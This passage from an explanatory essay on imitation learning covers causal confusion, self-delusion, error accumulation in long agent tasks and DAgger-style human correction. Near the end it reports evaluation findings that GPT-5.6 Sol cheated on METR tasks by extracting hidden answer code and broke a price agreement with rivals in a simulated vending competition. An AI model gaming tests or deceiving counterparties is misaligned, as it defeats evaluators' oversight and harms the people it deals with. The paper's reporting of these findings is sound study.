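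When the imitator couldn't see the previous action, its score approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew. An imitator that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the digit had a lower loss on recordings than the one that didn't, but scored worse in play.

The experimenters planted the clue in these tasks, so the results do not show how often such clues occur naturally. For that, de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. Wang's team trained the same driving network with and without a record of the car's recent positions:

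| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

### Finding the causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by training a policy for every possible set of causes. Suppose the clerk's screen shows three things: the evidence, the sum claimed and the tag. Each may or may not influence her, so there are 2³ = 8 possibilities. A list G of ones and zeros represents each possibility. For example, (1, 1, 0) means that the evidence and the sum influence her but the tag does not. Training a separate network for each list would be slow, so a single network learns them all. For each training example, the program draws a random G, sets the inputs marked 0 to zero, and gives the network the resulting inputs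 and G. Afterwards, an engineer can make the network ignore the tag by setting G to (1, 1, 0).

The recordings are not enough to determine which G is right. De Haan and colleagues used MountainCar to try a standard statistical test of whether a variable helps predict the action once the previous state and action are known. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, and the planted clue added 0.027. The test would have rejected all three, because the previous state and action determine the current state.

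The engineer therefore has to intervene, and there are two ways to do it. If the task yields a score, the imitator can act:

1. Draw a G and let the matching policy act for one whole episode.
2. Record the total score.
3. Fit a linear regression that gives each variable a weight, according to whether including it went with higher scores.
4. Draw the next G with a preference for variables with high weights, and repeat.
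5. Keep the most probable G at the end.

If the demonstrator is available, the engineer can ask her instead. The imitator acts under many different lists, and the program selects the states where the resulting policies disagree most. The demonstrator says what she would do in those states, and the program chooses the list whose policy best matches her answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, both methods identified the true causes. Letting the policies act recovered most of the lost score within tens of episodes. Asking the demonstrator took far fewer answers than DAgger, the standard method of collecting her corrections. DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar scores.

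The games were harder because another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 variables, and there are more than a billion ways to choose which of 30 variables a policy uses. The regression keeps the search manageable by treating each variable separately. Letting the policies act raised the score in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the score matched that of an imitator trained on compressed images without the digit. Asking the demonstrator did not help in the games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with her is an imperfect guide to the score.

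The method also depends on each variable describing only one thing. When the experimenters mixed the MountainCar variables, the score after asking the demonstrator fell from −140 to −165.

Choosing causes by score shifts the goal away from faithfulness in action, because it keeps the inputs that score highest even if the demonstrator never used them. The refund shop would also need a score that counts wrongful payments, which may take months to discover. During the search, some real customers would deal with policies that ignore their evidence.

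### Repeating the last action

The best-documented form of causal confusion is the *copycat problem*, in which an imitator repeats the demonstrator's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. An imitator that always repeats the last action predicts every moment correctly except the switch from brake to throttle, so if it drives the car itself, it never leaves the light.

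Wen and colleagues argue that the problem arises only when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the imitator can work out the previous action from what it sees. It can often do this from two successive camera frames. But a single frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers have a good reason to supply more than one.

To look for imitators that were merely continuing their own past actions, researchers trained imitators on two successive observations in six simulated movement tasks, then measured how well another network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. In Humanoid, the prediction error was 0.69 for the demonstrator and 0.018 for the imitator. Across the tasks, imitators with unusually predictable actions tended to score worse. One Walker2d imitator fell because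 it kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started to run.

Wen and colleagues' remedy uses only recordings. One part of the network summarises the observations, and another chooses an action from the summary. During training, an opposing network is trained to recover the previous action from the summary, and the summarising part is trained to prevent this. The opposing network also receives the correct next action, so that training removes only the information about the previous action that the next action does not share. Removing all of it would also remove information needed to choose the next action. The method improved scores significantly in a range of tasks, but the engineer has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading clue.

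*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) had already described a related failure in driving, called the *inertia problem*. A car that has stopped, say at a red light, stays stopped in nearly all the recorded moments that follow. An imitator that sees its own speed can learn that zero speed means no throttle, and then have trouble starting again.

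They trained imitators on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving by a program. With more data, a larger share of trips failed because the car stood still, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. To fix this, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn to use visible cues such as traffic lights and clear road. Some cars still got stuck, but in an unfamiliar town and weather the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to only 24 per cent in dense traffic.

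### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer and colleagues reject De Haan and colleagues' causal diagnosis. In the standard sense, state and action are *confounded* only if their relation in the recordings differs from the one an experimenter would find by setting the state. De Haan and colleagues attribute such a difference to the previous state and action, but the recordings contain both. Behaviour cloning learns the correct policy when every variable is observed, data is unlimited and the examples cover every situation.

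In the brake-light example, the imitator sees both the road and the dashboard, so it can encounter four combinations, with or without a pedestrian and with the light on or off. When a pedestrian steps out and the light is off, the driver brakes, whether or not someone has cut the light's wire. Enough recordings of all four combinations would therefore teach the imitator the right response to each.

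But two of the combinations are rare. The light is off with a pedestrian ahead only for the moment before the driver brakes, and it is on with an empty road only for the moment before she releases the pedal. If data are scarce or the model is too limited, errors concentrate in these rare states. An imitator that brakes by mistake on an empty road turns the light on, which puts it in one of these states, and it keeps braking. On this account, the failure is a case of covariate shift.

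Spencer and colleagues repeated some of the earlier experiments with better optimisation and different model classes, and found that plain behaviour cloning did reasonably well. Adding the previous action as an input slightly improved the MountainCar score, from −107.8 to −105.4, but in Walker2d it lowered the average score by about a sixth, with a wide spread between runs.

Some of the evidence for causal confusion could also be explained by gaps in the data. De Haan and colleagues say the telltale sign of causal confusion is that an agent performs worse when given more information. But *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that each extra input also makes the data sparser, because the recordings have to cover more combinations. The worsening of the inertia problem with more data is also only weak evidence against Spencer and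 colleagues, who expect enough data to cure it, because Codevilla and colleagues explain that their extra hours mostly repeated common situations. For example, more recordings of cars waiting at red lights would show few cars pulling away.

The accounts lead to different predictions when the recordings cover every visible combination and the model can fit them all. If limited data or a limited model caused the failure, the failure should disappear without anyone identifying the causes of the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrator acted on something the imitator can't see, the failure should remain, which Spencer and colleagues accept. Suppose half of the claims of a certain kind are honest, and the clerk phones to find out which before she adds her tag. In the recordings, every tagged claim deserves payment. If the imitator adds tags without making the call, only half of the tagged claims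 will deserve it, and more recordings would only strengthen the link between tag and payment.

A recent robotics result resembles a third possibility, a confusion that remains even when nothing is hidden. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave a large robot model unchanged and train a small network to add corrections to its actions. When a human operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model intended. Guo and colleagues prove that if the small network is given the intended action as an input, as seems natural, its task is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. The small network can then cancel the large model's action exactly, so the large model's skill is lost.

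In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large model succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time on its own. Corrections from a network that did not see the intended action raised this to 95 per cent, while corrections from one that did see it lowered the rate to 40 per cent. Guo and colleagues prove that no amount of data removes the shortcut. The drop in success, however, comes from training a small network to learn a whole task from a few takeovers. A larger network with many more examples could clone the operator well, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. Their account is therefore the better one unless something relevant is hidden, in which case the causal account is needed.

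### Robots that ignore their instructions

Since 2025, much of the evidence has come from *vision-language-action models*, which learn from robot recordings to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues trained one such model, π0, on two sets of recordings. One set showed a task filmed from camera position A, and the other showed a different task filmed from position B. When they gave the robot the instruction for the second task with the camera at A, it carried out the first task. The model had linked the camera position to the action and ignored the instruction.

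They explain this by the way engineers assemble large robot datasets from many separate collections, each with its own cameras and tasks. For two collections of equal size with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the link between viewpoint and task has strength

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and of tasks inside each collection, measured in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per collection, C is 0 and the strength is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With two equally common viewpoints and two equally common tasks in each, C is 4 and the strength falls to 0.5.

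The remedy is to record the missing combinations. Xing and colleagues added a third object, filmed from both positions. The robot's tendency to do the wrong task, scored by human judges, fell from 0.6 to 0, and its success rate on the swapped combinations rose from 0.2 to 0.75. Artificially generated views from the other camera position raised success to 0.55. In a simulation with ten tasks, however, using ten viewpoints instead of two reduced success on new combinations to zero, because each task then had its own viewpoint.

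These results favour Spencer and colleagues' account, since the instruction was visible all along and better coverage fixed the fault. They also show how ordinary tests can miss this fault. *LangForce* (2026) reports a model that succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time on 24 household tasks when trained with instructions, and 44.6 per cent when it had never seen one. The test scenes looked so much like the training scenes that the model could usually tell the task from the image alone.

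A food-packing robot in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) made a mistake similar to the one with the clerk's tag. In every recording, two burgers lay on the table and the operator packed one before turning to the fries, so a single burger on the table always meant that the first step was done. When the experimenters started with only one burger, the robot skipped it and went straight to the fries.

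Other models also fail more often when the camera moves. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that changes one feature of a simulated scene at a time, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 56.4 per cent of the time when the camera moves and 79.5 per cent when the instruction is reworded. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) describes success rates falling from over 90 per cent to below 30 when the camera moves. Neither the camera scores nor the rewording score can establish whether a model is causally confused. Moving the camera also makes every object look unfamiliar, and a robot that ignores instructions will do just as well when they are reworded. The swapped recordings of Xing and colleagues are better evidence of causal confusion because the robot competently did the wrong task.

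### Whether a remedy for one case works for another

One way to identify what caused a demonstrator's actions is to record where they were looking. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked people's eyes while they played 15 Atari games, then trained imitators to respond most strongly to the parts of the screen where the players had looked. They repeated the test with the previous action printed on the screen. The gaze-trained imitators scored an average of 13 per cent higher than plain behaviour cloning in the normal games and 27 per cent higher with the printed action. In Qbert, the printed action cut the plain imitator's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and gaze training raised it to 5,840. The method teaches an imitator where to look in an image, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues say it is not designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading clue is spread over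 time.

Demonstrators can also explain what their actions depend on. If a cup always stands beside a bowl in the recordings, a robot may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl instead of for the cup. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets teachers attach markers to the objects that matter and describe in words what they are doing. The robot uses this information only during training. In a user study, people needed fewer demonstrations and less total time to teach a task, and the robots performed better in new situations. The shop could ask the clerk to mark the evidence behind each decision, but only while she still works there.

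Other remedies make robot models rely more on instructions. *CofactVLA* (2026) processes each image a second time with the instruction masked, to estimate how much of the response comes from the image alone, and then suppresses the visual features that dominate the response. On a real robot in unfamiliar conditions, this raised the success rate by 52.3 percentage points. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a planner turns the instruction into simpler commands for the part that moves the arm. Rephrasing the instruction then lowers success only slightly, but moving the camera still cuts it by 78.8 points, to 9.8 per cent.

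The imbalance persists in newer systems. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the best overall score in its comparison on the same benchmark, 87.8 per cent, but its model scored 91.2 per cent when the wording changed and only 60.9 per cent when the camera moved. A competing model scored 14.9 points higher with a moved camera. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that directs the arm through function calls instead of producing continuous movements, did better in at least one such case. Guo and colleagues chose three tasks with altered cameras or starting positions because π0.5, a successor to π0, did badly on them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time on one of these tasks, putting a mug in a microwave, and 99.6 per cent once its prompts included records of human takeovers.

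Guo and colleagues conclude from the literature that each form of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. The general remedy is to keep asking the demonstrator what to do, which takes a lot of work. De Haan and colleagues designed their search over possible causes to be general, but Wen and colleagues note that every test of it planted the same misleading clue, the previous action.

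While the clerk is still there, the shop can hide the tag on some claims and add it to others at random, then see whether her decisions and the imitator's change. But someone has to suspect the tag first. Xing and colleagues showed that robot models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings, rely on misleading clues, but they did not identify which ones.

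## Treating one's own actions as evidence

Sometimes the refund clerk telephones the courier's depot to ask about a parcel, then writes "lost" or "delivered" in the case notes. The recordings include the note but not the call, just as they omit the call she makes before tagging a claim. An imitator trained on them learns to pay when the note reads "lost". Once it replaces her, it writes the note without the depot's answer. If half of such parcels were lost, it writes "lost" at random half the time, and then pays because of its own note.

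*Self-delusion* is the error of treating one's own action as evidence about facts that only the demonstrator knew. Unlike causal confusion, which is a mistake about why the demonstrator acted, self-delusion can occur even in an imitator that predicts the demonstrator as well as the recordings allow.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Both arrangements are equally likely. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The imitator learns from records of which box the demonstrator opened and what she found. In the records, she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

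Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that she opens. Someone who watches her open box 1 can apply Bayes' rule:

P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(θ=1) P(a=1 | θ=1) / [P(θ=1) P(a=1 | θ=1) + P(θ=2) P(a=1 | θ=2)]

= (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The prize is certainly in box 1, because she would not have opened it otherwise. When the imitator takes over, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it opens a box at random, as the records suggest. If it draws the same inference from its own choice, it becomes certain that the box holds the prize before looking inside, although the correct probability is ½.

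The mistake is in the term P(a | θ), the probability of choosing a box given where the prize is. For the demonstrator this is 1 or 0. The imitator chose without knowing θ, so its probability of choosing box 1, written q, is the same wherever the prize is:

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (½ × q) / (½ × q + ½ × q) = ½

As in the brake-light example, do() marks something that an agent set instead of merely observing. When the agent also makes an observation o, such as the contents of the box, the two rules are

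- after the demonstrator's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- after one's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The term P(a | θ) drops out of the second rule. An agent can learn from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

Opening the box ends the delusion at once, but in a noisier task it can last. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, one of which pays out three times in four and the others once in four. The demonstrator knows the best machine and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. If the imitator tries machine 3, wins nothing, and treats its own play as the demonstrator's, the play multiplies the odds on machine 3 against any one of the others by 0.6/0.1 = 6, while the failure to pay only divides them by 3. The probability that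 machine 3 is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3, although the only real evidence was against it. If the imitator instead treats its play as an intervention, it updates only on the failure to pay, and the probability falls to 1/13.

In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, imitators that treated their past actions as evidence settled on the wrong machine. One imitator played machine 3 nineteen times, although that machine paid out only five times. In three runs where imitators treated their past actions as interventions, they came to favour the best machine each time.

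*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model could mistake its own guess for evidence. A user asks about a research paper, and the model, unsure who wrote it, guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named a paper's author often knew who wrote it. The model therefore treats the name it has just written as evidence that Maxwell is the author, and writes more about Maxwell's authorship. To avoid this, a model would have to treat the user's words as observations and its own words as interventions, but ordinary pretraining treats both the same way.

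### Training against self-delusion

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose needs a demonstrator who is present during training and knows the hidden fact. Each round goes as follows:

1. The imitator gives a probability for each action, draws one and carries it out.
2. The demonstrator reveals what she would have done. The imitator's loss is −ln of the probability that it gave to her action. The program then discards her action, and the task continues from the imitator's.
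3. The task produces an observation, and the imitator's loss is −ln of the probability that it gave to that observation.

Ortega and colleagues call step 2 *counterfactual teaching*, because it concerns an action that nobody carried out, and step 3 *factual teaching*. Suppose the imitator writes "lost" in a claim while the clerk, who has made the call, watches. She would then refuse payment in half of such claims, so the imitator learns that its own note doesn't predict what she would do next. Ortega and colleagues prove that, with enough training and a flexible enough model, the imitator's action probabilities come to match the demonstrator's given the observations so far, with all the imitator's past actions treated as interventions.

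This resembles DAgger, which also asks the demonstrator what to do in states the imitator has reached. But DAgger was designed for unfamiliar states, and its advantage shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the demonstrator. When a fact is hidden from the imitator, the bias remains no matter how large the model is or how many recordings it has.

Recordings alone are not enough for counterfactual teaching. If the clerk wrote "lost" in a recorded claim and the imitator writes "delivered", the recording can't show what would have happened next. A different recording in which she wrote "delivered" is no substitute, because that parcel probably was delivered. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and argued that any solution must include assumptions about what is hidden.

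The problem disappears when nothing is hidden from the imitator. If the depot's reply appears on the screen, the note adds no information about the parcel, so it makes no difference whether the imitator treats the note as evidence. The problem also nearly disappears when other observations reveal the hidden fact, for example if the courier's tracking page is accurate.

Douglas and colleagues show that an imitator can also lose the delusion without a demonstrator, by training on the results of its own actions. They trained a small transformer on records of a game in which players open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game and five varied. The recorded players knew the whole code, so they always succeeded at the first attempt. The model could learn only the ten fixed settings, but it also learned to expect success after setting the other five. The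 researchers then trained it further on its own games, with failures labelled as failures. This reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's prediction that the lock would open and the true probability from 1.39 to 0.18. The model barely improved at opening the lock, succeeding in 16 per cent of games before the further training and 17 per cent after.

An agent can also misread its actions as evidence about its own skill. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, while starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most who start with a diamond later choose a heart and lose. A model that copies the winners therefore starts with a heart two times in three, even though it would follow a first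 diamond with two more and win. Each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, and so on towards certainty.

### Language models that continue their own mistakes

A language model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely even when it has all the facts it needs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests this with a deliberately easy task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to common words. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

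The models tested were Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. The scoring checked only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an earlier error did not make later answers count as wrong.

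To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then tested it at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. The drop due to length was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had nearly perfect accuracy. But as the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell further, even in these large models. They call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*.

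This drift is not self-delusion in the strict sense, because the dictionary and the new word are both in view and no hidden fact determines the right answer. Self-delusion also doesn't require a mistake, since an imitator that happens to open the right box is just as wrongly certain as one that opens the wrong box. The drift and self-delusion do share a cause if the writer's carefulness counts as a hidden fact. A text full of wrong sums probably came from a careless writer, so it is reasonable to predict another wrong sum. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe a drift towards a personality that makes errors.

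The most successful remedy Sinha and colleagues tried was *thinking*, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning writes out its reasoning before each answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue whatever pattern the text contains. Alternatively, it may help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each answer afresh. Asking a model to reason step by step without this training did not remove the effect of earlier wrong answers.

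When the prompt told Gemma3 models to recheck their previous total at each turn, accuracy improved early on but collapsed sooner, because the extra text filled the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once). The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved with self-checking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but the latest total contains everything needed to continue this task, whereas the refund imitator may need a message from 60 steps ago. In a related approach, from *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), the model repeatedly replaces its history with a summary and continues from that.

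Other experiments suggest that thinking does not fully solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts in the prompts of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10 to 20 per cent, and the new errors were similar in structure to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check removed the effect. A failed attempt at a reasoning problem may give a model more to copy than a wrong total does. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models were more likely to issue a command again after seeing it fail. They repeated the failed command exactly on 19 per cent of items, compared with 0 per cent before the failure. Most of this increase came from having the command in the text, and very little came from the error message.

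It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning spoils real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that similar behaviour appeared in roughly 20 per cent of the GAIA failures (research questions), 33 per cent in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48 per cent in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They caution that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of opinion.

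### Does reliability have to fall exponentially?

A well-known argument holds that agents built on language models must fail at long tasks. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of completing T steps without an error is

(1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 0.001, the chance of finishing without an error is 90 per cent for 100 steps, 37 per cent for 1,000, and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000. Unlike the T²ε bound, which adds up the losses from errors, this formula treats any error as the failure of the whole task. Sinha and colleagues associate the formula's assumptions with a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

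The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that ε is the same at every step and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It also does not determine how small ε can become. An agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps, so one that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long. Changing how a model is used can greatly change ε. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 failed to carry out even four additions in a single reply, while R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100.

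The best-known measurements on longer tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, this was 2 hours 17 minutes. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 should have succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 44 minutes. The measured figure was 25 minutes (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong). Success therefore falls more gradually with length than a constant error rate implies, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

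METR's results for individual tasks suggest why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had an even chance of success on every task, it would succeed on all six attempts at only one task in 64. So it seems to fail mostly because some tasks contain something it can't do, rather than through random slips that could happen in any task of that length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rose steadily with length outside that range. Human time is only a rough stand-in for T, since agents often take fewer actions than people.

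The horizons have also grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, although the uncertainty range for the second figure is 5 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, because they depend so heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. Its current tasks also cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

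Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a still longer test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with suppliers, some of them dishonest. A run takes many millions of tokens. If any wrong token ruined the business, an agent would need an error rate below one in 14 million for an even chance of getting through ten million tokens. Yet agents do finish the year in profit. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a competitive version with the highest average balance, $11,182. Futurism reports that in an earlier trial in a newspaper's offices, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

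Agents can survive such long runs because most errors are harmless or reparable. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined errors that agents made after recovering from an earlier one. Agents recovered from 57 per cent of these later errors without help, and from 76 per cent when the new error was of the same type as the old one. Repairing errors at the lower rate would cut the rate of lasting errors to 43 per cent of ε. The agent could then handle tasks about 2.3 times as long, but its success rate would still decline exponentially, as in the formula. For much longer tasks, agents must also make fewer errors or repair nearly all of them. The surrounding software affects both how often they make errors and how often they repair them. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes longer tasks with better software around it. Chen, Wang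 and Qu consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for some of the progress. It gives the model practice on its own output and rewards only successful attempts, so training favours correcting a mistake over continuing it. These results are therefore little evidence of how long a model trained only by imitation would keep working.

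They also show that an agent can stay competent over a long task without serving the purpose of the people it works for. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In the vending competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes Claude Fable 5's misconduct in the simulation to training that rewards such behaviour.

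METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs, as METR points out, depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. Its tests therefore largely leave out the hidden facts that cause self-delusion. An agent that can finish a day's programming alone may still write "lost" in the case notes when it cannot know what the depot would have told the clerk. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of them met the group's standard for an employee.

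## Human correction of the agent's own mistakes

While the refund clerk still works at the shop, she can supply the examples of recovery that her recordings lack. The shop lets the imitator handle some claims, and she says what she would have done at each point. *Interactive correction* means training on the demonstrator's answers in states that the imitator reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the standard method, DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

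### How DAgger works

1. Record the demonstrator at work and train a first imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator act for several whole trajectories.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done in every state that came up.
4. Add these pairs of states and answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new imitator on the combined data and go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep whichever imitator does best in a test.

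In step 3, the demonstrator's answers serve only as labels, and the task continues from the imitator's action. The method also lets the demonstrator act on a random share of the steps in early rounds, because a poor imitator acting alone would reach states that a better one never will. In the experiments by Ross and colleagues, however, letting the imitator act alone from the second round often worked best.

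The clearest test in "A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" used a human demonstrator, who steered a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart on a track that floats in space. A simple linear model learned to steer from the screen image. With behaviour cloning, recording more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 labels in each round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

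In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped from some distance before an obstacle. Its recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one, and players cloned from them often got stuck there. Under DAgger, the imitator also got stuck in the early rounds, but it received labels for those states and learned to get out.

### The guarantee and what it depends on

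As before, u is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the demonstrator acts from then on. Let ε be the share of steps on which the imitator's action differs from hers, measured this time in the states that the imitator reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that

extra cost ≤ uTε

For the proof, imagine 101 ways of handling a 100-step claim. In the first, the clerk takes every step. In the second, the imitator takes step 1 and she takes the other 99. In the third, the imitator takes steps 1 and 2, and so on until the imitator takes them all. Any two neighbouring versions differ only in who takes one step, t. The imitator took all the steps before it in both, and the clerk takes all the steps after it in both. Their expected costs can therefore differ only if the imitator's choice at step t differs from hers, which has probability εₜ, and then by at most u. Adding up the differences from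 the first version to the last gives

extra cost ≤ uε₁ + uε₂ + … + uε_T = uTε

Unlike the classical argument, this proof counts only the damage that would remain after each mistake if the clerk took over immediately, and counts the imitator's later mistakes separately.

If the clerk can repair any slip with a loss of two steps, the bound for ε = 0.001 is 100 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.2 steps per claim, instead of the classical 10. But the classical ε is measured on held-out recordings, while this bound requires the imitator to be right 999 times in 1,000 with the customers it has made angry. If it is right only 99 times in 100 with those customers, the bound rises to 2 steps.

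DAgger guarantees that one of the imitators it produces will be nearly as accurate in its own states as the best policy in the model class is on the states from all rounds combined. It does not guarantee any particular ε, because even that best policy may make many mistakes. For example, a small model may not be able to handle both calm and angry customers well, and more rounds of labelling won't change that. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, like a bowl. Linear models can have such a loss, but neural networks generally don't.

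The size of u also depends on which kind of faithfulness the cost measures. If the cost is the number of steps on which the imitator's choice differs from the clerk's, u is at most 1, because the clerk makes every choice after she takes over. DAgger's bound for faithfulness in action is therefore Tε in every task. For faithfulness in outcome, u can be anything up to T, but it is small when the demonstrator can return to her usual states within a few steps.

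### Errors that nobody can undo

Suppose the imitator wrongly reports a customer for fraud early in a claim, and the customer refuses to deal with the shop again. Even if the clerk then took over, she could not return the claim to the course it would have taken under her. The mistake spoils all the remaining steps, so u is close to 100 and the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10, the same as for behaviour cloning.

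Because u is a maximum, one such action is enough to spoil the bound even if the clerk could repair every other mistake. The same proof gives a more informative figure if it counts the two kinds of error separately. If nine errors in ten cost two steps and the tenth costs 100, the bound is

100 × (2 × 0.0009 + 100 × 0.0001) = 1.18

and the irreversible errors, a tenth of the total, account for 1.0 of it.

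Correction can still make such an error rarer. When the clerk reviews the claim, she labels the moment before the report with a different action, and the next imitator learns from that label. Her labels for the later steps help little, because no action by then leads back to normal. The shop also has to let the imitator make the mistake with a real customer before she can label it. Robots have the same problem. *Physical AI* notes that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan. For actions like these, a person has to step in before the error.

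### The trouble with labelling without control

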